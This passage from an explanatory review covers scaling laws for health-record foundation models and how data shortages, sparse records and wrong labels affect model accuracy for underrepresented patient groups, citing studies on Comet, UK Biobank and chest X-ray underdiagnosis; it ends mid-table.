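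To find the best compromise, researchers fix the budget and train models of many sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allows. Plotting loss against model size gives an isoFLOP curve ("iso" means equal), which is usually U-shaped. The smallest models cannot represent enough patterns, and the largest process too few tokens to learn them. The researchers fit a parabola to the curve, with model size on a logarithmic scale, and take its lowest point as the best size for that budget. They repeat this for several budgets and fit two formulas to the lowest points:

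*N*_opt = *A* · *C*^*α*

*D*_opt = *B* · *C*^*β*

*C* is the computing budget, *N*_opt the best number of parameters and *D*_opt the best number of tokens. *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the results. The exponents must add up to about 1, because *C* is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*. They determine how to divide a larger budget between a bigger model and more tokens.

*Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to apply the method to health records. It used MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients admitted to a Boston hospital's emergency department or intensive care between 2008 and 2019. Waxler and colleagues then repeated the analysis on Cosmos, with ten model sizes from 2 million to 1 billion parameters. Nagarathnam and colleagues later repeated it for Comet's successor.

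| | *α* | *β* | With ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, MIMIC-IV | 0.58 | 0.44 | 3.8 times the parameters, 2.8 times the tokens |
| Waxler and colleagues, Comet | 0.520 | 0.512 | 3.3 times the parameters, 3.3 times the tokens |
| Nagarathnam and colleagues, successor | 0.52 | 0.50 | 3.3 times the parameters, 3.2 times the tokens |

The exponents agree fairly well, and those from Cosmos are close to the published ones for ordinary text (0.49 and 0.51). Estimates of the best ratio of tokens to parameters vary much more. Waxler and colleagues put it at about 1,000 tokens per parameter, far more than for text. Nagarathnam and colleagues put it at about 75, after they had tuned the training settings, shuffled the data more thoroughly and changed the tokens. So the high ratio probably came largely from how Comet was trained, not from the nature of medical data.

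The ratio of tokens to parameters determines how large a model a given set of patients can support. Comet's training data contain 136 billion tokens. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, one pass through the data is enough to train a model with 136 million parameters. At 75, it would be enough for about 1.8 billion, although the two teams' tokens are not strictly comparable.

Zhang and colleagues' models stopped improving at a much smaller size. They trained on records from 217,466 patients, or 267 million tokens. When they used 20 simulations per patient to predict a return to hospital within 30 days, the AUROC rose from 0.679 with 1 million parameters to 0.740 with 9 million, but models with 28 million to 256 million parameters all scored between 0.739 and 0.747. According to the fitted formulas, models of those sizes need more than 10 billion tokens, at least 37 times what the team had. The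 larger models also began to overfit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data caused the plateau, which is plausible, but they did not test this by varying the number of patients.

### Comet on 78 tasks

Many earlier models of health records had a narrow base. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 review of 84 of them by Wornow and colleagues, which concluded that developers had often trained them on limited data and tested them on tasks with little bearing on actual care. Comet's evaluation was much broader. Waxler and colleagues trained three versions, Comet-S, Comet-M and Comet-L, with 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters, and tested them on 78 tasks without any further training. For comparison, they trained separate models for each task on up to 5 million patient histories. The strongest of these were usually gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that adds up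 many small decision trees. A selection of the AUROC results:

| Task | Best task-specific model | Comet-S | Comet-M | Comet-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.718 | 0.706 | 0.723 | 0.770 |
| Sudden worsening of heart failure, 2 years | 0.788 | 0.767 | 0.799 | 0.827 |
| Sickle cell crisis, 2 years | 0.886 | 0.884 | 0.898 | 0.913 |
| Heart attack in patients treated for hyperlipidaemia, 1 year | 0.855 | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.809 |
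| Stroke in patients treated for hyperlipidaemia, 3 years | 0.879 | 0.799 | 0.808 | 0.837 |
| New chronic obstructive lung disease, 2 years | 0.828 | 0.807 | 0.826 | 0.839 |
| New alcohol use disorder, 2 years | 0.822 | 0.753 | 0.768 | 0.801 |
| New heart attack, 2 years | 0.852 | 0.802 | 0.804 | 0.801 |

Performance on nearly every task improved with the size of the model, and it tracked the fall in training loss so closely that Waxler and colleagues could predict it with a fitted curve. Comet-L beat the task-specific models on 10 of 14 tasks for patients with type 2 diabetes, and on four of five tasks that involved a sudden worsening of a chronic disease. It matched or beat them on six of ten tasks for patients with high blood pressure. For patients treated for hyperlipidaemia, or high levels of cholesterol and other blood fats, it did worse on all eight tasks, by 0.007 to 0.046, and Waxler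 and colleagues do not know why.

For new diseases, Comet-L had the higher PR-AUC on all six tasks but the higher AUROC only on lung disease. For alcohol use disorder, it had a lower AUROC than the best task-specific model but a higher PR-AUC (0.072 against 0.027). Tied scores of zero may explain much of this difference. They lower AUROC more than PR-AUC, because 60 simulations can still rank the highest-scoring patients reasonably well.

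The PR-AUC lead is also less certain than the six-out-of-six result suggests. Each test used about 5,000 patients, around 500 of whom developed the disease, and the team reweighted the results to match the disease's true rate. For alcohol use disorder, one healthy patient in the sample counts for about as much as 30 ill ones, so a few healthy people with high scores can change the result considerably. For new asthma, PR-AUC was 0.030 for Comet-S, 0.083 for Comet-M and 0.065 for Comet-L, which looks more like noise than a trend.

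### What the largest model's gain measures

Comet-L's training set of 106 million patients contains only 136 billion tokens, so training on 1.7 trillion tokens took about 12.5 passes through the same records. The table gives this calculation for all three models, along with their average AUROC on 18 tests of recognising a disease of the liver, pancreas, gallbladder or joints around the time of diagnosis.

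| | Comet-S | Comet-M | Comet-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 62 million | 119 million | 1 billion |
| Tokens processed | 90 billion | 160 billion | 1.7 trillion |
| Passes through the training records | 0.7 | 1.2 | 12.5 |
| Average AUROC, 18 diagnoses | 0.682 | 0.700 | 0.739 |
| AUROC, return to hospital | 0.706 | 0.723 | 0.770 |

Comet-S processed at most about two thirds of the records, so the step to Comet-M added patients as well as parameters. The step to Comet-L added no patients, because Comet-M had already gone through the whole training set once. That step still brought about two thirds of the total gain on the 18 diagnoses and nearly three quarters of the gain in predicting return to hospital. These gains came from a model eight times larger and ten times as much training on the same records.

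A model with a billion parameters would probably still gain more from new patients' records than from a twelfth pass through old ones. Comet's results cannot show how much more, and neither can the exponent *β*, because it describes tokens processed, whether or not the model has processed them before.

The successor, Curiosity-0826-4B, doesn't settle the question. Epic now calls the Comet models Curiosity, and Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity—and the Future of Healthcare AI* (2026) announced that researchers who use Cosmos would gain access to them from February 2026. The newer model has 4.3 billion parameters and was trained on the records of 49 million children and adults. Its training used 756 billion tokens, 56% fewer than Comet-L's, in about two and a half passes over the data.

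In adults, Nagarathnam and colleagues' model had an AUROC of 0.799 for return to hospital, compared with 0.772 for Comet-L in the same test. For six new diseases, the AUROC changed by between −1.7% and +1.9%. The error in predicting laboratory values fell by 18% to 46%, probably partly because the model used finer result bands. Nagarathnam and colleagues changed the patients, the tokens, the model size, the length of history and the training method together, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one change.

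### Adding patients, or only enlarging the model

Gao and colleagues did vary the number of patients. They trained more than 80 models on random samples of 10%, 25% and 50% of their 901,769 training patients and on the full set, stopping each model when its loss on held-out patients no longer fell. They then used the best model size for each amount of data to predict the first occurrence of seven diseases, including dementia, heart failure and pancreatic cancer. They excluded cases that began within a year of the prediction, which makes the task harder than Comet's.

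| | 10% of patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC, 2 years | 0.755 | 0.780 |
| Average AUROC, 5 years | 0.723 | 0.752 |
| Average PR-AUC, 2 years | 0.034 | 0.040 |
| Average PR-AUC, 5 years | 0.103 | 0.116 |

Training on ten times as many patients reduced the ranking error by about a tenth at both horizons. Even this slightly overstates the effect of the extra patients, because the best model for the full data also had 144 million parameters, while the best model for the samples had 47 million.

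Gao and colleagues conclude that a hospital will usually gain more from additional patients than from additional parameters, but their figures support this only for models that are already large enough. Increasing the model from 0.7 million to 2.8 million parameters raised the five-year AUROC from 0.706 to 0.748, more than the tenfold increase in patients did. Beyond 144 million parameters, accuracy levelled off and then fell.

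In *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model*, Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the model and kept the patients the same. They used a random sample of 32 of the 519 hospitals in a Japanese insurance claims database, with 2.3 million patients. They trained models of five sizes, from 2.2 million to 101 million parameters, to fill in a hidden 15% of the tokens in each record. They then trained each model further on 100, 500 or 1,000 labelled patients to predict whether, within one year, a patient would be newly diagnosed with high blood pressure or chronic kidney disease, or newly prescribed one of two drugs.

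The pretraining loss fell with every increase in model size, from 8.22 to 5.74. The two disease predictions were best with 32 million or 101 million parameters, but the two drug predictions stopped improving at 11 million. Aratake and colleagues suggest that doctors prescribe these drugs according to guidelines, so there is less for a large model to learn. Training the 11-million-parameter model took 54 hours, and training the largest took 232. Unlike in Zhang and Waxler's study, a lower loss did not reliably bring better predictions.

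The best of the five transformers had a higher PR-AUC than gradient-boosted trees on every task, though picking the best of five gives the transformers an advantage. Results improved throughout as the number of labelled patients grew. The number of patients used for pretraining stayed the same, so the study does not show whether adding data from the other 487 hospitals would have helped.

Taken together, the four studies fit the idea that more patients can support a larger model, although their data and methods differ too much for an exact comparison:

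| | Patients in training | Size at which accuracy stopped improving |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 217,466 | About 28 million parameters |
| Gao and colleagues | 901,769 | About 144 million |
| Aratake and colleagues | 1.6 million | 11 million for drugs, 32 to 101 million for diseases |
| Waxler and colleagues | 106 million | Still improving on most tasks at 1 billion |

### Rare diseases and small groups

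None of these studies gives a learning curve for a rare disease or a small group of patients. Gao and colleagues report the effect of more patients only as an average over seven diseases, so it is unclear whether predictions improved for pancreatic cancer, by far the rarest. Trained on all the data, RAVEN had an AUROC of 0.693 and a PR-AUC of 0.002 for pancreatic cancer over two years. Aratake and colleagues discarded every diagnosis and drug code that occurred fewer than 10,000 times, which left 936 diagnoses.

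Comet's results for joint and connective tissue diseases offer some indirect evidence that larger models improve on rarer diseases, but by less. Waxler and colleagues looked for about 1,000 test patients with each of nine diseases. They found the fewest for systemic sclerosis, mixed connective tissue disease and inflammatory muscle disease, which suggests that these are the rarest. From Comet-S to Comet-L, the AUROC rose by an average of 0.028 for these three and 0.057 for the other six. With so few diseases, the difference could be due to chance, or the rarer ones could be harder to tell apart from similar diseases.

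Sickle cell disease is a more encouraging case. Only 1,933 of Comet's 11.8 million test patients met the criteria for the sickle cell test, which implies roughly 17,000 in the training data, but Comet-L still predicted their crises with an AUROC of 0.913. However, a third of these patients had a crisis within the test's two-year period, and some had earlier crises on record, so the model could use past crises to predict new ones. Curiosity-0826-4B had AUROCs of 0.820 to 0.847 for children with the disease, compared with 0.915 for adults.

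Waxler and colleagues also checked whether pairs of events occur together as often in simulated futures as in real ones. The agreement was good, and the error for pairs of diagnoses, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell from 0.117 with Comet-S to 0.102 with Comet-L. The check used 20,000 patients, too few to test rare pairs well, since a pair found in 1 person in 100,000 would be expected only 0.2 times among them. It did not test combinations of three or more events.

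The situation is similar for groups of patients. Comet's training data include about 386,000 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, more than the whole of MIMIC-IV, but they make up only 0.4% of the total. Waxler and colleagues write that they did not investigate performance and calibration within specific subpopulations. An appendix does plot AUROC by demographic group for five of the 78 tasks, but only for Comet-L, so it doesn't show whether small groups gained as much as large ones when the model grew.

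Nagarathnam and colleagues report their new model's results in children by age group, the most detailed breakdown so far. They left children under two out of the tests on asthma and sickle cell crises because these events were too rare at that age to measure performance reliably.

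## Which patients are missing from the data, or poorly recorded

Medical datasets can represent a group of patients poorly in three ways. They may include few people from the group, hold few entries about each person, or give the wrong diagnosis for many of them. The same groups often have all three problems, but the remedies differ. Collecting more records of the usual kind helps when there are too few patients, but it does not fill the gaps in each person's record or correct wrong diagnoses.

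### Few patients from the group

Children are the best-measured example of an underrepresented group. A team led by Cincinnati Children's Hospital reviewed more than 200 public collections of medical images and found that 6,026 of the 512,608 patients of known age, or 1.2%, were children. Children make up about 22% of the US population, according to Cincinnati Children's *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (2026). A third of the datasets gave no ages, according to AuntMinnie's *Children 'almost invisible' in public imaging datasets*.

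Part of the gap exists because children have fewer scans than adults, so their share of imaging examinations is a fairer benchmark. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, reports that this share is 4% in seven American health systems. Even by that measure, the public datasets contain less than a third of the children they would if they matched it. The shortage is mildest in ultrasound, with about 6 adult images for every child's image, and far worse in X-ray (128 to 1), MRI (298 to 1) and CT (317 to 1).

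These ratios still overstate how well the data cover children, because a few collections supply most of the children's images. In the earlier version of the study, 70% of the children's X-rays came from one dataset of hand X-rays for judging bone age, and all the children's ultrasound images came from one dataset of heart scans. A developer who wants chest X-rays of toddlers has far fewer to use than the totals suggest. In addition, eight of the 180 datasets in that version left out patients' ages, even though the older public data they reused included them.

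Erdman and colleagues trained four networks to detect an enlarged heart, each on a different collection of chest X-rays taken almost entirely from adults. They tested the networks on X-rays of healthy children aged 10 or under from a hospital in Vietnam, so every detection was a false alarm. All four networks gave more false alarms for younger children. A young child's heart takes up more of the chest than an adult's, so a normal child's X-ray resembles that of an adult with an enlarged heart. Adjusting the contrast of the images did not solve the problem. With enough X-rays of children, a model could learn that the normal proportions change with age.

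In 2020, Stanford researchers looked at more than 70 studies that had trained diagnostic algorithms on American patients. The data came overwhelmingly from California, Massachusetts and New York, with little or nothing from the other 47 states (summarised in Stanford HAI's *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, 2020). Two of the most widely used public X-ray collections still come from those states, CheXpert from Stanford and MIMIC-CXR from Boston.

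*From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* (2026) cites a 2022 review of 7,314 clinical AI studies, in which ten high-income countries supplied 71% of the datasets and the United States alone supplied 41%. It also cites a 2023 review of 110 MRI datasets that found none from low- and middle-income countries, where more than 80% of the world's people live. These reviews are a few years old and count datasets, which can differ greatly in size, so they give only a rough idea of where the patients come from.

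### Few entries for each patient

Some patients are in the data but have nearly empty records, partly because healthy people rarely need care. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 people who had received anaesthetics at an American medical centre. Patients with severe, life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients. Developers often clean a dataset by keeping only patients with plenty of data, and a model trained on such a dataset will learn mostly from sick people.

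Records are also less complete for people who have trouble getting care. Zink, Luan and Chen (2024), in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, compared health records with survey answers from 134,513 volunteers in All of Us, a large American research programme. More than half had delayed care or had trouble paying for it in the previous year. For 29 of 37 conditions, these people were more likely to report an illness that was absent from their record. Among people who reported high blood pressure, the diagnosis was missing from the records of 47% of those who had delayed care or had trouble paying for it, and 41% of the rest.

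The researchers then trained a model on the records to predict who would be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes within two years. It correctly predicted 66% of the new cases among people with standard access, but only 58% among those with money problems and 57% among those who had delayed care. When the team added illnesses that patients had reported themselves, without adding any new patients, the figure for people with money problems rose to 69%.

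The gap is less certain than it looks, because only about 310 of the 52,046 people in this test (0.6%) developed diabetes. With so few cases spread across all the groups, the published margins of error of less than one percentage point seem too narrow. The AUROC also did not differ significantly between the groups. However, the outcome came from the same records, so people with undiagnosed diabetes counted as healthy, and the model may have missed more cases among people with poor access to care than the figures show.

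A missing test result is also information. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) describes 707 patients of a hospital system in North Carolina. All of them had a blood pressure reading, but more than 99% had no result for homocysteine, a substance in the blood. Doctors measure homocysteine only for particular reasons, so for most patients a missing result means that no doctor saw a reason to order the test.

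A model can also predict a recorded diagnosis quite well from whether somebody ordered a test, whatever the result. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) looked at UK Biobank volunteers whose long-term blood sugar was in the diabetic range when they joined. Among those whose family doctor had measured it in the previous year, 99% already had diabetes on record, compared with only 39% of the others.

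Gaps in patient records are misleading when they have different causes in different patients. Suppose 1,000 patients have no blood sugar test on file. Of these, 900 see a doctor regularly, and the doctor saw no need for the test; 2% of them have diabetes. The other 100 avoid doctors because of the cost, and 12% of them have diabetes. In total, 30 of the 1,000 have diabetes, so a model whose only input is the missing result will estimate everyone's risk at 3%, a quarter of the true risk for people who avoid doctors. Data on ten million patients in the same proportions would give the same estimate, only more precisely. The model needs another input that separates the two groups, such as how often each person visits a clinic.

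Access to scans differs in similar ways. In American emergency departments, children from racial and ethnic minorities and children with public insurance get fewer scans than white children with private insurance, according to AuntMinnie's *Despite pediatric ED imaging capability, race and insurance gaps remain*. Better hospital services for children did little to narrow the gap.

### Wrong labels

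Missing tests can also put wrong labels in the training data, because many developers take a patient's outcome from a test result and count everyone without a result as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes how this affects a group that doctors test less often than another with the same risk. More of the group's ill patients are labelled healthy, so the model underestimates the group's risk. If doctors follow the model, they will order even fewer tests for that group, and the next round of data will be worse.

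Testing one group less than another does not always make a model perform worse for that group. Chang and colleagues show that if two groups have the same mix of characteristics and the same risks, a model cannot tell them apart and will perform equally well in both. If one group has more high-risk patients, testing the lower-risk group less creates no gap in how well the model ranks patients by risk, at least under the simplified conditions of their proof. Testing the higher-risk group less can create a gap. Unequal testing can also create one when the same symptoms carry different risks in each group, as with heart attacks in women and men.

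A small example shows why extra data does not help here. Suppose 20% of the patients in a group have a disease, and the model only has to estimate that rate. One dataset has correct labels, while in the other doctors missed 30% of the cases, so only 14% of patients have a recorded diagnosis. The table gives the range in which 95% of estimates would fall.

| Patients from the group | Correct labels | 30% of cases missed |
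|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2% to 27.8% | 7.2% to 20.8% |
| 10,000 | 19.2% to 20.8% | 13.3% to 14.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9% to 20.1% | 13.9% to 14.1% |

With correct labels, the estimate closes in on 20%. With wrong labels, it closes in on 14%. In symbols:

average squared error = (recorded rate − true rate)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

Here *p* is the recorded rate and *n* is the number of patients. More patients shrink only the second term. With 10,000 mislabelled patients, the first term makes up more than 99% of the error. Suppose doctors offer treatment when the estimated risk is above 15%. With 100 mislabelled patients, the estimate would exceed 15% by chance about a third of the time, but with a million it almost never would, and the whole group would go without treatment.

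The usual performance figures may not reveal the problem. If doctors miss cases at random, the model can still rank patients within the group correctly, so the group's AUROC stays high. The error appears in calibration and in comparisons with patients from other groups, but a calibration check won't detect it if the test data contain the same wrong labels.

### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

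The best-known case of label bias involves a commercial algorithm that gave patients risk scores, which American health systems used to choose who received extra care. Patients at or above the 97th percentile entered the programme automatically, and doctors decided about those between the 55th and 96th. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) compared Black and white patients with the same score and found that, at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

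The algorithm predicted future health costs, which its makers used as a measure of how much care a patient needed. On average, the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to treatment. The cost predictions were accurate for both races, so checking them against actual costs did not reveal the bias. The team calculated that correcting the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

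Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* recounts that the researchers took the result to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on a larger dataset of more than 3.5 million patients and found the same bias. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the algorithm to predict a mixture of future costs and the number of active chronic conditions, which cut the bias by 86% on one measure.

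More inputs can also make a biased label more harmful. A patient's distance from a clinic may help to predict spending but be only weakly related to illness, so adding it would make the cost predictions more accurate and the choice of patients worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs affects which patients an algorithm selects for the same care programmes.

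*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method for deciding whether a group needs more data or a different label. A small network learns to compress and rebuild each group's data, and its learning curve is used to estimate how many cases the group needs. Among 1,024 patients from the care programme data, Black and white patients with high costs differed significantly on this measure. The difference disappeared when high risk was defined by the number of active chronic conditions, which suggested that cost was the wrong label.

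### Missed disease in chest X-rays

The evidence that wrong labels cause unequal results is weaker for chest X-rays. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on three large public collections, separately and together, totalling 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with an abnormality on the X-ray whom the model labelled "no finding". In the Boston collection, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans with low incomes. It was also higher for Hispanic women than for white women. In a collection from the US National Institutes of Health, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, though the figure for the over-80s rests on only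 37 X-rays labelled "no finding".

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspect that the labels are a source of bias. Software had extracted them from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for every group. The reports themselves may also be biased, because doctors miss some diseases more often in women, Black patients and poor patients. The team found that groups whose disease was missed more often also had fewer false alarms, and argued that random errors would have increased both.

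Differences in how common a disease is could also explain that pattern. If a disease is less common in a group, a model trained on correct labels will tend to give its members lower scores. A single alarm threshold for all patients will then miss more of the group's ill members and raise fewer false alarms among its healthy ones. Patients under 20 had far fewer abnormal X-rays than older patients, so the threshold probably explains at least some of the age gap. The 2025 paper on data and labels also cites a check of the "no finding" label, which found that errors did not differ significantly by race or sex but were more common in patients over 80.

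Newer models have not closed the gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a difference of about 20 percentage points in underdiagnosis between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 in the Boston data. Choosing which patients to add can help, but the gap between two groups can shrink even as the model gets worse for both. In the 2025 experiments on chest X-rays, this method reduced the difference in AUROC between Black and white patients for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) by 29%, but AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients and from 0.67 to 0.63 for white patients.

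### Measuring the wrong labels directly

Researchers can count missed diagnoses in UK Biobank because staff took blood from the volunteers when they joined, whether or not a doctor had wanted a test. Jeong and colleagues compared the results with the health records of 186,449 participants. They then trained two sets of gradient-boosted trees on the same inputs from the records, using recorded diagnoses as the labels for one set and blood test results for the other. Each model picked the 10% of undiagnosed people who seemed most worth testing.

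| | Diabetes | Chronic kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with blood results in the disease range who had no diagnosis or treatment on record | 19% | 32% | 62% |
| Share of these who got one within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Shortfall in cases found by the model trained on recorded diagnoses | 26% | 23% | 29% |

Finding one case of anaemia took 11 tests with the model trained on blood tests and 15 with the model trained on diagnoses, and would have taken 33 with random testing. Borderline cases cannot explain the shortfall, because it grew from 29% to 48% when the team counted only more severe anaemia. Some of the unrecorded cases were still probably borderline results that a doctor had reasonably left alone, and a single blood test does not establish a disease.

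For diabetes, the whole shortfall came from non-white participants. The model trained on diagnoses found 32% of their undiagnosed cases, and the model trained on blood tests found 89%. The second model did this by selecting 74% of non-white participants without a diagnosis, of whom only about 3% had a result in the diabetic range. Part of the difference may come from the test, which can read higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar.

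By contrast, doctors recorded anaemia more often in non-white participants and in people from the most deprived areas, even after the researchers allowed for its severity. The reason is unclear. Errors in recorded diagnoses can therefore favour a disadvantaged group, and a developer who assumes the direction of the bias may correct it the wrong way.

The study also shows how a biased test set can make the wrong model look best. Jeong and colleagues compared models trained on four kinds of label, one of which was a new diagnosis within five years. The model trained on those later diagnoses ranked first when they judged the models by later diagnoses of anaemia, but last when they used the blood results.

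### What the makers of commercial products report

Buyers of medical AI usually cannot check how a product performs in a particular group of patients. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies of 252 radiology products, published up to November 2024. Of these studies, 392 described their patients by age, sex or ethnicity, but only 77 (14% of all 545) reported both the number of patients and the product's performance for any such group. Only eight did so for race or ethnicity. Neither newer studies nor those funded by the manufacturer were more likely to report results by group.

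Walston and colleagues use a simple formula to show how much a good average can hide:

lowest possible sensitivity in a group = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity)/*x*

Here *x* is the group's share of the ill patients in the test (the review uses its share of all the patients as an approximation). The formula assumes that every missed case belongs to the group. One chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up about 47% of the patients, so its sensitivity in women could be as low as 66%. Asian patients made up 14% of a typical dataset, so the product could miss every ill Asian patient and still reach 84% overall. These are worst cases, and actual gaps are probably much smaller.

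Publishing results by group is of limited use if the groups are too small. Walston and colleagues estimate that a test of tuberculosis-detection software needs at least 139 infected patients of each sex to measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points. By similar calculations, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined probably had too few.

Regulators' files are also incomplete. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* reports that only 3.6% of the files for AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include patients' race or ethnicity, and fewer than 1% include any information on income or social position. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no performance figures by age, sex or ethnicity for any of the approved radiology products it covered in Japan.

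Boston Children's' *AI-enabled medical devices are burgeoning, but many haven’t been tested in children* describes a review of 876 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by March 2024. Only 149 were labelled for use in children, and makers reported using children's data in development for just 19% of those. Another 15% had been validated only on adults. A third of radiology AI device trials and 42% of cardiovascular ones excluded pregnant women, and many excluded people who do not speak English, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

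## How error in a small patient group depends on the group's own numbers

A model usually makes mistakes more often with patients from a group that has few members in its training data, even when their records are complete and correctly labeled. Adding patients from the group usually helps, but how much depends on what causes the mistakes, because some would remain however many patients were added.

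### Bias, variance and noise

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a group's error into three parts. The split uses a thought experiment in which researchers train the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample of patients, and compare all the predictions for one patient.

group error = noise + bias + variance

Variance measures how much the predictions change from one sample to the next, and it is large when a model has few similar patients to learn from. Bias, in the statistical sense, measures how far the average of those predictions is from the best possible prediction from the same inputs. Noise is the error that remains even with the best prediction, because two patients with identical records can have different outcomes.

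If patients have a 20% risk of dying, models trained on three different samples might predict risks of 15%, 25% and 35%. The error of each prediction is its squared difference from the patient's outcome, which is 1 for death and 0 for survival.

| Part | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.160 |
| Bias | (0.25 − 0.20)² | 0.0025 |
| Variance | average of (0.15 − 0.25)², (0.25 − 0.25)² and (0.35 − 0.25)² | 0.0067 |
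| Total | | 0.169 |

Adding patients from the group reduces the variance. A more flexible model reduces the bias, for example when a straight-line formula fits most patients but risk rises along a curve in one group. Only new information, such as an extra blood test, reduces the noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups differ in noise, a model can have the same error in both only if it gets more inputs or predicts less well than it could for at least one group.

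One study tested the idea on 25,879 adults in intensive care in Boston. A simple model used the words in each patient's notes from the first 48 hours to predict death in hospital. White patients made up 71% of the data, but the model's error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4%, and highest for patients recorded as "other", who made up 15%. Death rates don't explain the pattern either, since Hispanic and Black patients had similar death rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but very different error rates.

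Error fell in every group as the training set grew. Some gaps between groups narrowed, but others did not, which suggests that noise or bias caused them. Among patients with cancer, the error rate ranged from 12% to 30% between ethnic groups. Chen and colleagues suggest looking for groups of patients like these and then deciding whether to collect more cases or more inputs for each patient.

A test on census data separated the two effects more clearly. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and it missed a larger share of high earners among women than among men. This gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. According to the fitted curves, a gap of four percentage points would remain with unlimited data.

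### A formula for one group's error

A group also benefits from data on other patients, because a model can learn what pneumonia looks like from anyone's X-ray. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, therefore use a learning curve with two sample sizes:

error_g ≈ σ² · *n*_g^(−*p*) + τ² · *n*^(−*q*) + δ

Here *n*_g is the number of training patients from the group and *n* is the total number from all groups. The coefficient σ² sets how much of the error only the group's own patients can remove, and τ² sets how much patients from any group can remove. The exponents *p* and *q* determine how fast each part shrinks as patients are added, and δ is the error that remains however many are added.

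A simple case shows why both sizes matter. Suppose blood pressure affects risk in the same way in two groups, but one group has a higher baseline risk. The model can learn the effect of blood pressure from every patient, but it can learn how much higher the group's baseline risk is only from that group's own patients. Rolf and colleagues show that in ordinary linear regression, the part of the error that depends on the group's own size is proportional to 1/*n*_g.

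The table uses made-up values for a group of 3,000 patients in a dataset of 100,000, with *p* = *q* = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. In the third column, σ² is 2 and τ² is 1, so the group's own patients matter most. In the last column, σ² is 0.2 and τ² is 10, so the model learns mostly from patients in general.

| Change to the dataset | Patients added | Error if the group's own patients matter most | Error if patients in general matter most |
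|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.090 | 0.085 |
| Add patients from the group only | 3,000 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| Double the dataset in the same proportions | 100,000 | 0.078 | 0.075 |
| Add patients from other groups only | 100,000 | 0.089 | 0.076 |

In the first situation, adding 3,000 patients from the group helps almost as much as adding 100,000 ordinary patients, while adding 100,000 patients from other groups barely helps. In the second, doubling the dataset works well, and it hardly matters which group the new patients come from. Whether a larger dataset will help rarely observed patients therefore depends largely on how much they have in common with everyone else.

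Real groups can fall into either situation, sometimes within one dataset. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to a model that classifies photographed skin lesions as malignant or benign, using 1 minus the AUROC as the error. For patients aged 55 and over, the fitted τ² was about zero, so images of younger patients made no measurable difference to the error. With the fitted exponent of 0.20, halving that error would take 32 times as many images of older patients. For younger patients, both terms mattered, and images of older patients reduced the error. Many combinations of values fit such curves about equally well, and Rolf and colleagues warn against taking the fitted numbers literally.

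The formula also assumes that adding patients never makes a model worse. In the skin data, one source study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of benign lesions. When the team left that study out, the AUROC on images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

### The mix with the lowest average error

A developer who can afford only a fixed number of patients has to decide how many should come from each group. One might expect the average error to be lowest when the dataset has the same proportions as the population, with small groups paying the price. Rolf and colleagues prove that under their formula this is wrong. If every group has the same exponents, the best share for a group is proportional to

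(γ_g · σ_g²)^(1/(*p* + 1))

where γ_g is the group's share of the population. For a group that makes up 3% of the population, with *p* = 0.5 and the same σ² as everyone else, the best share is 9%. The reason is that the first patients from any group teach a model the most. At the population's own proportions, one more patient from the small group lowers the average error 5.7 times as much as one more from the large group, even after allowing for how few people benefit.

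With 100,000 patients and the values σ² = 2 and τ² = 1 from before, the errors are:

| Small group's share of the dataset | Error in the small group | Error in everyone else | Average over the population |
|---|---|---|---|
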